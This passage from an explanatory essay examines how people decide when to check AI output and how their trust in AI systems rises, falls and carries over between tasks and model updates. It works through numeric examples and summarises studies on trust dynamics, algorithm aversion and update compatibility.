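The clerk can also rely on the model too little, by refusing to use it at all. Suppose she needs 30 minutes to do the payroll by hand, and does so whenever she finds the model's answer wrong. Using the model with checks takes k + (1 − p) × 30 minutes on average, which is less than 30 minutes when p exceeds k/30, or about 0.07. When p is 0.95, it takes her 3.5 minutes, so a model that is much too unreliable to use unchecked can still save her most of the work.

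Rabanser and colleagues draw a similar distinction between assisting a person and replacing one. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system. They credit human review with making AI coding assistants popular despite their imperfect reliability.

### Checks that miss errors

Real checks find only a fraction c of the errors, so unchecked use is better when p > 1 − k/(cL). With a check that finds half of them, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.80 for the notes and from 0.999 to 0.998 for the payroll. A worse check justifies less checking because it catches fewer errors in the same two minutes.

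The errors that checking misses are the greater danger. At a success rate of 0.95, half of the payroll errors would get past the clerk, and she would lose an average of 50 minutes per run to them, on top of the time she spends checking. She would do better to spend 30 minutes doing the payroll by hand, provided she makes no mistakes of her own. At 0.99, she would lose only 10 minutes to the remaining errors and should start using the model. When checks are poor, a gain in capability can therefore warrant starting to use a model in a high-stakes job, even though unchecked use is still unwarranted.

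Her own error rate matters as well. If she gets 2% of payroll runs wrong by hand, those mistakes add an average of 40 minutes per run, bringing the manual method to 70 minutes. Using the AI at 0.95 and checking its output is then the better choice, even if the check misses half the errors. People who compare an AI system with a perfect worker will tend to rely on it too little.

### Unknown success rates

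These calculations treat p, the success rate, as known, but it rarely is. Suppose a user checks every answer and finds no errors. To be 95% confident that the success rate is above 0.90, she needs 29 correct answers in a row, or about an hour of checking at two minutes each. To be equally confident that it is above 0.999, she needs about 3,000, or 100 hours of checking. If the developer replaces the model halfway through, the answers she has already checked may no longer be a good guide. So the note-writer can find out from experience whether to stop checking, but the clerk in practice cannot, however well people learn from experience.

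Uncertainty about p does not change the threshold for a single answer. If the note-writer thinks 0.85 and 0.99 are equally likely, her average estimate is 0.92, and she should skip the check on a single answer. But if she expects to ask hundreds of questions, checking the first few dozen will help her find out which figure is right. It therefore makes sense to check a new system more than the threshold requires and ease off later.

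Published success rates can give a user a starting point, but they vary widely between tasks. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents, working autonomously, succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models, 35% at launching it and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. Unchecked use is worthwhile only when L, the loss from a missed error, is less than k/(1 − p), where k is the burden of a check and p is the success rate. The loss must therefore be less than about five times the burden of a check at a 79% success rate, and less than 1.3 times at 25%.

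OpenAI also reports that the success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. By the same calculation, skipping the check was worthwhile in March only if an error would cost less than 1.3 times as much as the check. By October, that limit had risen only to 1.9 times, so although the assistant had become much more useful, researchers could safely leave hardly any more of its work unchecked.

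Benchmark results may not carry over to a user's own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that projections from METR's benchmark greatly overstate the length of real research tasks AI can complete. He finds that the length of task AI can complete with 80% reliability on OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October than those projections imply. METR accepts part of this criticism. It describes its tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work and found that agents do worse on messier ones.

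In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to another of METR's own caveats, that very few of its tasks are "punishing". This is a particular problem for high-stakes work, where users most need an accurate success rate and METR has the fewest comparable tasks. Better models may not make that rate easier to measure. In a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

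### Errors that cluster on hard cases

A single success rate also hides how errors are spread across tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest.

When errors cluster like this, the best policy is often to check only some answers. Suppose the note-writer asks 100 questions. The model is right 99% of the time on 90 routine ones and 59% of the time on 10 hard ones, which gives an average of 95%.

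| What she checks | Minutes spent checking | Average minutes lost to missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Everything | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Only the 10 hard questions | 20 | 18 | 38 |

If she went by the average success rate, which is above her threshold of 0.90, she would check nothing, yet checking the hard questions cuts her losses by more than half. The benefit shrinks if questions hard for the model are also hard for her. If she finds only half of the errors on the hard questions, her total rises from 38 minutes to 79. Clustering makes no difference for the payroll clerk in this example, because even the routine success rate of 0.99 is below her threshold.

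To check selectively, people have to recognise the hard cases. A model's stated confidence could help them if it has good discrimination, meaning it is higher when the model is right than when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that reports about 70% confidence in every bug it flags. If 70% of the bugs are real, the agent is well calibrated, but a programmer can't tell from its confidence which ones to check. An agent with good discrimination is useful even if its percentages are wrong, because a company can automate the half of the work with the highest confidence and send the rest to a person.

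Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where it was worse in some of the newest models. The clear gains in calibration therefore help people judge how far to rely on a model overall, but help much less in deciding which answers to check.

Users can also find doubtful cases by running the model twice and comparing the answers. This works best on tasks where the model's results vary. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the two answers will agree and the comparison won't reveal the mistake.

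### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

One might object that measuring reliability separately is unnecessary, since a capable enough model will also be reliable. A model that is always right is perfectly consistent and can accurately report complete confidence in every answer.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be reliable, but they call the argument "practically vacuous". They point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic agent benchmarks, and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two imperfect models can have the same accuracy but very different reliability. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its users can identify and guard against, while the other fails on different tasks each time. A model can also do well on a benchmark but much worse when users word the same requests differently.

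Their reply is convincing for models that succeed 60% or even 95% of the time. The point about harder benchmarks is weaker because it concerns researchers more than users. A payroll run doesn't get harder when somebody publishes a harder test. If a model's success rate on payroll reaches 99.99%, a separate consistency score will add almost nothing for that job. The clerk would still need evidence that the rate was that high, and thousands of correct runs on tidy files would not show how the model handles columns in a different order.

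## How successes and failures change trust

The payroll clerk would need thousands of checks to learn her model's error rate, but she will form an opinion of the model within a week. Each answer it gives her is right or wrong, and she may or may not find out which. She gives some weight to what she has seen, and her trust rises or falls. At any of these steps, her trust can become higher or lower than the model's capability warrants.

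### Two models of changing trust

Lee and Moray (1992) built an early model of this process in *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems*. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which could run automatically or by hand. As Yang, Schemanske and Searle recount in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants rated their trust after every trial over three days, and a pump developed a fault in two trials. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

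In Lee and Moray's time-series model, trust after each trial depends on trust after the previous one, on how well the plant performed and on whether a fault occurred. A simplified version is:

trust now = φ × previous trust + A × performance − B × fault

Here "fault" is 1 if there was a fault and 0 otherwise, and φ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of trust that carries over from one trial to the next. If φ is 0.8 and a fault lowers trust by 20 points, trust is still 16 points lower one trial later, but only about 2 points lower after ten trials. The effect of a fault therefore fades almost completely, though a new fault still lowers trust by 20 points however long the person has used the plant.

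Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model in which experience accumulates instead. It has two running totals, a for good experience and b for bad:

trust = a / (a + b)

Guo and Yang treat trust as a Beta distribution, which assigns probabilities to values between 0 and 1 and has an average of a / (a + b). The starting values of a and b represent the person's attitude before first use. Each success adds a fixed weight to a, and each failure adds another fixed weight, usually a larger one, to b.

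As the totals grow, each new outcome changes trust less. Suppose a user starts with a = 3 and b = 1, which puts her trust at 0.75, and weights successes by 1 and failures by 3. If the system fails on its first task, her trust drops to 3/7, or 0.43. If it fails after 50 successes, her trust drops only from 0.98 to 0.93.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who worked with four simulated drones and reported their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's trust, they used typical weights from the other 38, that person's first ten reports and every tenth report after that. The predictions were typically off by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 for Lee and Moray's model and 14 for a third model, Optimo. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged Optimo, because Guo and Yang removed its data on when people took over from the robot.

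Most of the 39 users gave failures more weight than successes. But four reported almost no trust regardless of what the drones did, and some others' trust fluctuated far more than the model predicted. A single rule can therefore describe the typical user fairly well but mispredict individuals.

### How much more a failure counts

Yang and colleagues measured how single successes and failures affected trust. They showed 75 people 150 pictures and then, in 40 trials, asked which of two pictures they had seen before. Participants chose, received a recommendation from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust from 0 to 100.

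| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When the participant's own answers were the same, a failure changed trust about three times as much as a success. At that ratio, trust rises overall only if the aid is right more than 72% to 76% of the time. In another experiment, Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues found that trust tended to rise when a system's accuracy was above about 70% and to fall when it was below.

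However, larger drops don't prove that people give failures more weight. In Guo and Yang's model, someone who weighs failures and successes equally and whose trust is 0.75 loses about three times as much trust from a failure as she gains from a success, because she expected a success.

Trust at the end of Yang and colleagues' experiment is a better guide to how much failures count relative to successes. It averaged 57 with the 70% aid, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid. It would have been close to 70, 80 and 90 if successes and failures had counted equally. If trust had settled by then, these averages imply that a failure counted between 1.4 and 2 times as much as a success. The participants had only 40 trials, so their initial trust may still have affected the result.

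The participants also judged the aid partly by how things turned out for them. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points when someone gave up a right answer to follow it, but by 3.7 points when they kept their own answer, although the aid was equally wrong both times. A right recommendation raised trust more when it corrected a mistake than when it confirmed what the person already thought.

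Skilled people may therefore gain less trust from the same successes, because they would have been right anyway. They may also lose more trust after failures, although the evidence for this was weaker. This could help explain why the most experienced developers in Stack Overflow's survey were the least likely to report high trust in AI output, though their ability to spot more of its errors could also contribute.

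### Errors that users don't notice

For a system with a constant success rate r, trust in Guo and Yang's model eventually settles at:

long-run trust = (r × success weight) / (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

Suppose a user gives failures three times the weight of successes, which is more than Yang and colleagues' participants seem to have given them. If the system is right 70% of the time and she notices every failure, her trust, meaning the success rate she expects, settles at 0.70/(0.70 + 3 × 0.30), or about 0.44. That is 26 percentage points below the system's actual success rate.

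Now suppose she notices only one failure in five and takes the others for successes. Out of 100 answers, 94 seem right to her and 6 seem wrong, so her trust settles at 94/(94 + 18), or 0.84. She overtrusts the same system by 14 points. If the missed failures had no effect on her trust, instead of counting as successes, it would settle at 0.80, which is still too high.

| System's success rate | Trust if she notices every failure | Trust if she notices one in five |
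|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| 95% | 0.86 | 0.97 |

A system that is right 70% of the time can earn almost as much trust as one that is right 95% of the time if its errors are harder to spot. An update that replaces obvious nonsense with plausible mistakes could nearly double a user's trust without making the system more accurate.

Her trust would match the 70% success rate if she noticed about 42% of the failures. She would give too much weight to the failures she saw and miss the rest, and these two mistakes would cancel out until failures became easier or harder to notice.

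### When the system improves

Guo and Yang assume that a system's ability stays constant, which they list as a limitation. Applying their rule to a system that improves shows how slowly trust could rise. If the system succeeds in 70 of its first 100 trials and the user notices every failure, then, ignoring the starting values, a is 70 and b is 90, so trust is 0.44. The system then improves to a 95% success rate. Over the next 50 trials, it succeeds 47.5 times and fails 2.5 times on average, which raises a to 117.5, b to 97.5, and trust to only about 0.55.

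Her trust would reach 0.70 after about 230 trials at the new level, and 0.80 after about 830. A colleague who used the same weights but first tried the system after the improvement would trust it at about 0.86, so the two could disagree for months about a system that performs equally well for both.

This delay depends on the assumption that old experience never fades. If each new trial reduced the weight of everything before it by 2%, her trust would reach about 0.68 after 50 trials at the new level. People who forget old failures, or who deliberately discount them when a new version comes out, will adjust faster. Someone who stopped using the system at 0.44 would take longer to adjust, because she would have no new successes to count.

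Experiments with improving systems suggest that trust can follow capability even more slowly than the model predicts. Researchers at Dalhousie University had people judge whether images contained more blue or more orange, with help from an automated aid whose accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials. Nobody told the participants whether they or the aid had been right. Their trust fell throughout, even after the aid became perfect. The researchers suggest that people concluded early that the aid was useless and stopped checking whether it had improved.

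The low starting point seems to have mattered. When another group at Dalhousie began with an aid that was right 70% of the time, their trust rose as the aid improved to 100%. An aid that is right half the time on a question with two possible answers is no better than a coin toss, and few AI products perform that poorly at the tasks they are sold for.

Without feedback, people may also judge an aid by their own opinion, which makes some of its right answers look wrong. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and the aid is always right. She will disagree with it on one question in five. If she counts each disagreement as a failure of the aid, and failures weigh three times as much as successes, her trust in a perfect system will settle at 0.80/(0.80 + 0.60), or 0.57. Pareek et al. (2024) similarly argue that better accuracy helps restore trust after errors only if people can detect it, which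 they may be unable to do when the system knows more than they do. Even when they can detect it, trust often doesn't recover completely.

In two later Dalhousie experiments, with 80 people each, trust hardly changed whether the aid improved or got worse. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked participants to answer before and after seeing the aid's recommendation. Participants' reliance did change. When they disagreed with the aid, they tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was clear.

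In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told people the right answer after every trial, so anyone could have noticed when the aid became more or less accurate. Trust still didn't follow the aid's reliability. People who began with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout than people who began with one that was right half the time. Feedback alone therefore can't be relied on to correct miscalibrated trust.

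That experiment also counts against Guo and Yang's model. Both groups saw the aid succeed 225 times and fail 75 times, in opposite orders. A model that only adds up successes and failures predicts that both groups will end with the same trust, however it weights each, but the groups showed no sign of converging. Their first impressions seem to have mattered more than the total number of successes and failures.

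*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a doctoral thesis from Eindhoven, reports similar anchoring in longer and more realistic work. It combines laboratory experiments on legal decisions and delivery planning with interviews of logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Early experiences sometimes kept people from adjusting well when the system's performance changed, so they temporarily relied on it too much or too little. People also grew more tolerant of a system's errors as they became more familiar with it, so trust can recover, though the thesis notes that this may not always be appropriate.

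### The timing and severity of errors

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether early errors damage trust more than late ones. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, a summary of research led by Antino Kim, reports that people lose more trust when errors come early, even if the system is accurate afterwards. But in a student experiment presented at the Berlin University Alliance, people rated an AI system as more trustworthy when its error came early, although the timing did not affect how far they followed its advice.

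Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. They asked 364 people to imagine they were either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children from harmful images. Each person watched a classifier judge 14 images. In most groups, the classifier made one mistake at the beginning, the end or a random point, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The other groups saw no mistakes. An earlier sample of 117 people had rated how severe the possible mistakes were.

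Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. The average was 3.35 when the classifier made a minor mistake on the last image and 2.72 when the mistake was severe, although it had classified the other 13 images correctly in both cases. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

This response to severity may be reasonable rather than biased, since a system needs to be more reliable when its errors do more harm. A user also learns from a severe mistake what kind of error the system can make, which she can't learn from its success rate.

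Timing had a much smaller effect. Trust averaged 3.11 after an early mistake and 3.01 after a late one. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that had seen no mistakes, the effect of timing only just remained statistically significant, and the evidence that severe mistakes damaged trust more when they came late became inconclusive.

They also conclude that people are less forgiving when the stakes are high, which may well be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Compared with seeing no mistake, seeing a severe mistake at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting and 0.55 in the social media setting, and only the military drop was statistically significant. But each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people, so the study could easily have missed a real drop of half a point. The setting also had no significant effect on trust overall.

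Researchers may disagree about timing partly because they measure trust at different points. Suppose the user who starts at 0.75 and weighs failures three times as heavily sees 13 successes and one failure. If the failure comes first, her trust drops to 0.43, then climbs to 0.80. If it comes last, her trust climbs to 0.94, then drops to 0.80. Her final trust is the same under Guo and Yang's rule, but an early failure keeps it lower for most of the session.

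An early failure is therefore more dangerous when people are free to leave, because someone at 0.43 may never see the 13 successes. Lee and Moray's model, in which the effect of old faults fades, predicts that a late failure will harm trust measured at the end more than an early one. Freel and colleagues kept all participants until the last image and asked about trust straight afterwards, when a late error would have its greatest effect. They couldn't observe whether trust would have recovered the next day.

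### Abandoning an algorithm after it errs

The best-known evidence that people give up on machines too quickly comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants forecasted outcomes such as how well business students had done in their course. Some first saw how a statistical model performed on the task. All then chose whether a person's forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. In the first experiment, about two thirds of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with about a quarter of those who had.

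The model's forecasts were imperfect but better than people's. Even participants who saw it outperform a human forecaster became less likely to choose it. Giving failures extra weight can't fully explain this, because the same participants saw the human make larger errors. They seem to have held errors against the model that they would forgive in a person.

Later studies qualify this finding. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same three researchers, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Its participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, so its result is compatible with the earlier finding. People may prefer algorithms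 at first and lose that preference when they see errors.

Berger, Adam and colleagues (2021) found in *Watch Me Improve* that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they didn't know, but relied less on the algorithm once they had seen both make errors. This effect disappeared when people could see the algorithm learning from its mistakes, which suggests that they object partly to errors they expect a machine to repeat.

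Germann and Merkle (2023), in *Algorithm Aversion in Delegated Investing*, did not find the effect. Participants could tie their earnings to a human fund manager or an investment algorithm, and they lost confidence in the algorithm no faster than in the manager after poor results. Investors expect losses even from good managers, which may make a single failure less damaging to trust. Aversion also depends on the task, so the 2015 result is better read as a possible reaction than as a general rule.

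People sometimes blame the human expert as well as the AI. *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) describes an experiment in which a human expert gave advice with help from an AI assistant. Errors in the advice were the main cause of lost trust, and they also lowered participants' opinion of the expert's competence.

### From simple aids to language models

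Most of the numbers above come from simple simulated aids. Yang and colleagues' aid recommended one of two pictures, the Dalhousie aid chose between two colours, and Freel and colleagues decided in advance which images their classifier would get wrong. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes each outcome is a clear success or failure that the user learns about immediately.

Language models often break both assumptions. A summary can be accurate apart from one invented figure, and a programmer may discover a bug weeks after accepting the code. The user also has to decide how much of a failure to blame on her own instructions. A failure weight of two or three estimated from pictures therefore doesn't automatically apply to a chatbot.

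The general pattern seems to carry over to language models. In an experiment where people asked one trivia questions, their trust dropped immediately after an error. Once the answers were good again, trust recovered much more slowly than participants' ratings of how reliable the answers were. Trivia is an easy case, though, because the answers are short and usually either right or wrong.

*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* covers a different setting, in which people had to identify deepfakes with advice from an AI. Its computational model indicates that people's willingness to agree with the AI depended on their trust in it, which changed with how capable they expected it to be. This supports the idea that people update their trust, but not any particular estimate of how much failures affect it.

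There is less evidence about whether people change their behaviour after an AI system fails. Fike, Wang and Bashir reviewed six studies in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (2026) and concluded that falling trust doesn't reliably lead to an equal fall in reliance. Only one of the six, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to AI errors. Its participants reported somewhat less trust afterwards but still relied on the system too much.

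When long answers are hard to check, trust may depend more on the share of errors users notice than on the weight they give each one. Developers can run code to find some of its errors, but someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract she hasn't read has no similar test. If the summary wrongly omits a clause and she never finds out, she will count it as a success and trust the chatbot more.

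## How trust carries over between tasks and model versions

Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task, so people infer how well it will do new work from what they have already seen it do. For example, someone who can't check a chatbot's summary of a contract may judge the summary by how well the chatbot corrected her spelling, which she can check. When the developer replaces the model, people have to infer again.

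### From one question to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how seeing a language model's answer to one question changes people's expectations of its answer to another. Each participant estimated how likely the model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey, which never named the model, produced 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks in two widely used benchmarks.

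Most random pairs of questions left people's expectations of the model unchanged, so Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change them. By BERT's estimates, people revise their expectations after a wrong answer in 46% of random pairs and after a right answer in 32%. For example, a wrong answer about chemistry is likely to affect how well people expect the model to do on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom doesn't affect what they expect of its arithmetic.

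Judging from one correct answer what else someone can do often works with people, but it can fail with a language model. After seeing a correct answer to an economics problem, people became more confident that the model could do a basic sum. Meta's Llama 2 got the economics problem right and the sum wrong. It also worked out where one player ended up after players on a football team swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical problem.

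A more capable model can do worse in use if people overestimate what else it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose two users each have ten questions in each of these three subjects. The first user sees that her model can do only arithmetic, gives it just the arithmetic questions, and gets ten right answers. The second sees her model succeed at arithmetic and multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it all 30 questions, so a third of the answers she gets are wrong.

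Whether the second user is worse off depends on how much time each error wastes. If a right answer saves five minutes and a wrong one wastes 20, the arithmetic model saves 50 minutes while the more capable one loses 100. If a wrong answer wastes only two minutes, the more capable model saves 80 minutes and is the better choice.

To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues compared BERT's estimates of people's expectations with the answers of eight models. Their score is:

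score = average of [y × b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)] / average of [y + α(1 − y)]

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the chance of success people would give it, and a wrong answer matters α times as much as a right one. A user should rely on the model when b is above α/(1 + α), so someone with an α of 99 wants to be 99% sure.

| How sure the user must be | GPT-4 | Alpaca, a much smaller model |
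|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 (best of eight) | 0.466 (worst) |
| 90% | 0.408 (best) | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.393 (best) |
| 99% | 0.379 (worst) | 0.392 (best) |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences, but the differences between models are small. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. People would have expected either model to answer those questions correctly a little over 60% of the time, and GPT-4 only one or two percentage points more often.

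The score also divides by the number of errors, so it measures how well people anticipate a model's errors, not how many they accept. If people accept wrong answers at about these rates, they would accept about 13 from a model that makes 20 errors in 100 answers, and about 37 from one that makes 60. The arithmetic example proves that people can do worse with a better model, but the GPT-4 result shows only that GPT-4's errors were slightly harder to anticipate.

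No one seems to have published a repeat of the study on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models fail on different questions, and Vafa and colleagues point out that people's expectations may change as they learn more about what models can do. In a related study, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose when acting for a human user. Their predictions were closer to the average person's choices than to GPT-4o's.

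### Judging AI by what people find hard

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) suggests that people make these mistakes because they assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 school mathematics problems. It solved 82%, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how many people found a problem difficult.

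Participants expected both people and ChatGPT to do worse on problems that more people had failed. For every ten-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, they lowered their estimate of a person's chance of solving it by 6.5 points and ChatGPT's by 3.2. They seem to have known that human difficulty affects ChatGPT less than it affects people, but to have underestimated the difference. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard one.

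The same assumption can make people trust AI too much or too little. A model may pass a business-school exam but miscount the letters in "strawberry". Someone who judges it mainly by the exam may trust it with simple jobs it can't do, and someone who judges it mainly by the miscount may refuse to use it for hard jobs it does well.

In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI system, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people succeeded 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was to give easy problems to people and hard ones to the AI, for an average success rate of 72%. Yet 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for everything, which yields 66%. When Dreyfuss and Raux removed the AI's name and other humanlike features,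 that share fell to 15%.

Dreyfuss and Raux also built a theoretical model of how this assumption affects adoption as AI improves. In the model, people adopt AI later than they should, then use it even for tasks that humans still do better. Trust can therefore lag behind capability at first and exceed it later, even if the way people reason doesn't change.

They found a related effect outside the laboratory with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes. Half saw mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. The others saw equally useless answers that no reasonable person would give. Trust fell 75% further in the second group, and 39% of that group chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the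 first. Few in either group went on to use Dewey (1.3% and 3.3%), so there is little evidence about later use.

Dewey answered most questions well, so its strange mistakes were a poor guide to the quality of its next answer, though such mistakes would be a good reason to distrust a human adviser.

### An uneven boundary at work

Skilled workers, too, can do worse work when they misjudge what a model can do. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, those with access finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better. On a business problem chosen to be beyond its abilities, consultants with access were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

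Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of AI capability jagged because tasks that seem equally difficult can fall on opposite sides of it. Different consultants worked on each side of the boundary, so the experiment doesn't show that success on one task caused anyone to overtrust GPT-4 on another. It does show that relying on GPT-4 for the wrong task can make people's work worse. A newer model might solve the problem GPT-4 got wrong, but its users would have to find out where its own boundary lies.

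### From task to task with one assistant

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied 240 people who did three tasks in random order. In each task, participants used a simulated assistant for ten questions and learned the right answer after each one. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures.

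Participants carried some of their trust in the assistant from one task to the next. For every ten points more accurate they believed it to be at the end of one task, they expected it to be three points more accurate at the start of the next. If one person finished the picture questions believing that the assistant was right 85% of the time, and another finished the grammar questions believing it was right 45% of the time, they would begin travel planning 12 points apart, even though the assistant is right 60% of the time for both. Participants then adjusted their beliefs about half as fast as Bayes' rule prescribes, so a mistaken starting point would take longer to correct.

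Biswas and colleagues found that the assistant's actual accuracy on one task predicted what people expected on the next, as long as the analysis left out their earlier beliefs. Because the order of the tasks was random, this can't be explained by some people being more optimistic about AI. Such optimism could make a person's beliefs about two tasks similar even if nothing carried over, so the researchers also allowed for lasting differences between participants.

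Biswas and colleagues' standard for rational trust, a complete reset between tasks, is too strict for real models. If models that do well on one task tend to do well on another, success on the first is evidence about the second, so some trust should carry over. In the experiment, a script set the accuracy levels, so participants had no such connection to discover.

People seem to overestimate how closely an AI's different abilities are connected. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Lee and See would call this low functional specificity.

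### From one AI system to others

Distrust can also spread to systems a person has never used. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2022), Longoni, Cian and Kyung ran 13 studies with 3,724 people on errors by government AI systems, such as those that allocate benefits. People who learned that one algorithm had failed became more doubtful about other algorithms. Those who learned of an official's mistake generalized less from it to other officials. Longoni and colleagues attribute the difference to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are.

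Biswas and colleagues describe two similar findings. Richardson and colleagues found that a poor algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. Manoli and colleagues found that people who saw one AI system behave harmfully came to distrust AI systems in general, and that they generalized less when a human behaved harmfully.

This spread of distrust is sometimes justified. Two products with different names may run on the same underlying model, so an error in one is good evidence about the other. But a benefits algorithm and a translation app probably have little in common, and a failure in the first is almost no evidence about the second. Most users don't know whether two products share a model, so a developer can improve its own system and still lose trust because of another developer's failure.

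### Updates that break a learned habit

A user who has worked with one system for months may know its weaknesses, but an update can change them. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) showed that an update can make a system more accurate and still make the system and its user perform worse together. This happens when the new version makes errors on cases that the old one got right and the user had learned not to check.

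A clerk might use an AI system to read 100 invoices a day, 80 printed and 20 handwritten. The old version reads every printed invoice correctly but only 8 of the handwritten ones, so it is 88% accurate. The clerk has learned this pattern and checks only the handwritten invoices. Each check takes two minutes and catches any error, so all 100 invoices end up correct.

The new version reads all 20 handwritten invoices correctly but misreads 4 of the 10 printed ones in foreign currencies. Its accuracy is 96%, eight points higher than before. If the clerk keeps to her habit, she checks the 20 handwritten invoices, which no longer need it, and misses all four errors, so only 96 invoices end up correct despite the improvement. If each missed error takes 20 minutes of her time, her total time changes as follows.

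| Version and policy | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, checks handwritten invoices | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| New version, same habit | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| New version, checks foreign-currency invoices | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The update triples her costs at first, but would halve them once she learned where the new errors were. But she has stopped checking printed invoices. If she checked five at random each day, she would have a 23% chance of finding an error on a given day, and she might need to find several before noticing that they all involve foreign currencies. If she received a notice listing the new weaknesses, she would not have to search for them.

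If the four errors fell on random printed invoices, no amount of learning would make her as well off as before. Checking all 80 would take 160 minutes, so she would do best to check nothing and lose 80 minutes to errors, twice the time she lost to checking and errors with the old version.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In the example, the old version read 88 invoices correctly and the new one reads 84 of those correctly, so compatibility is 84/88, or about 95%. An update that fixed 8 of the 12 handwriting errors and added no new ones would also be 96% accurate, but its compatibility would be 100%. The clerk could then keep working as before without missing an error.

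Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates in a game in which people inspected simulated products with advice from an AI system. Updates that added errors where people had learned to trust the advice made the person and the AI perform worse together, even though the advice was more accurate overall. They also found that ordinary retraining on more data can introduce such errors, and that developers can reduce them by penalising new errors during training, often with a small loss of accuracy.

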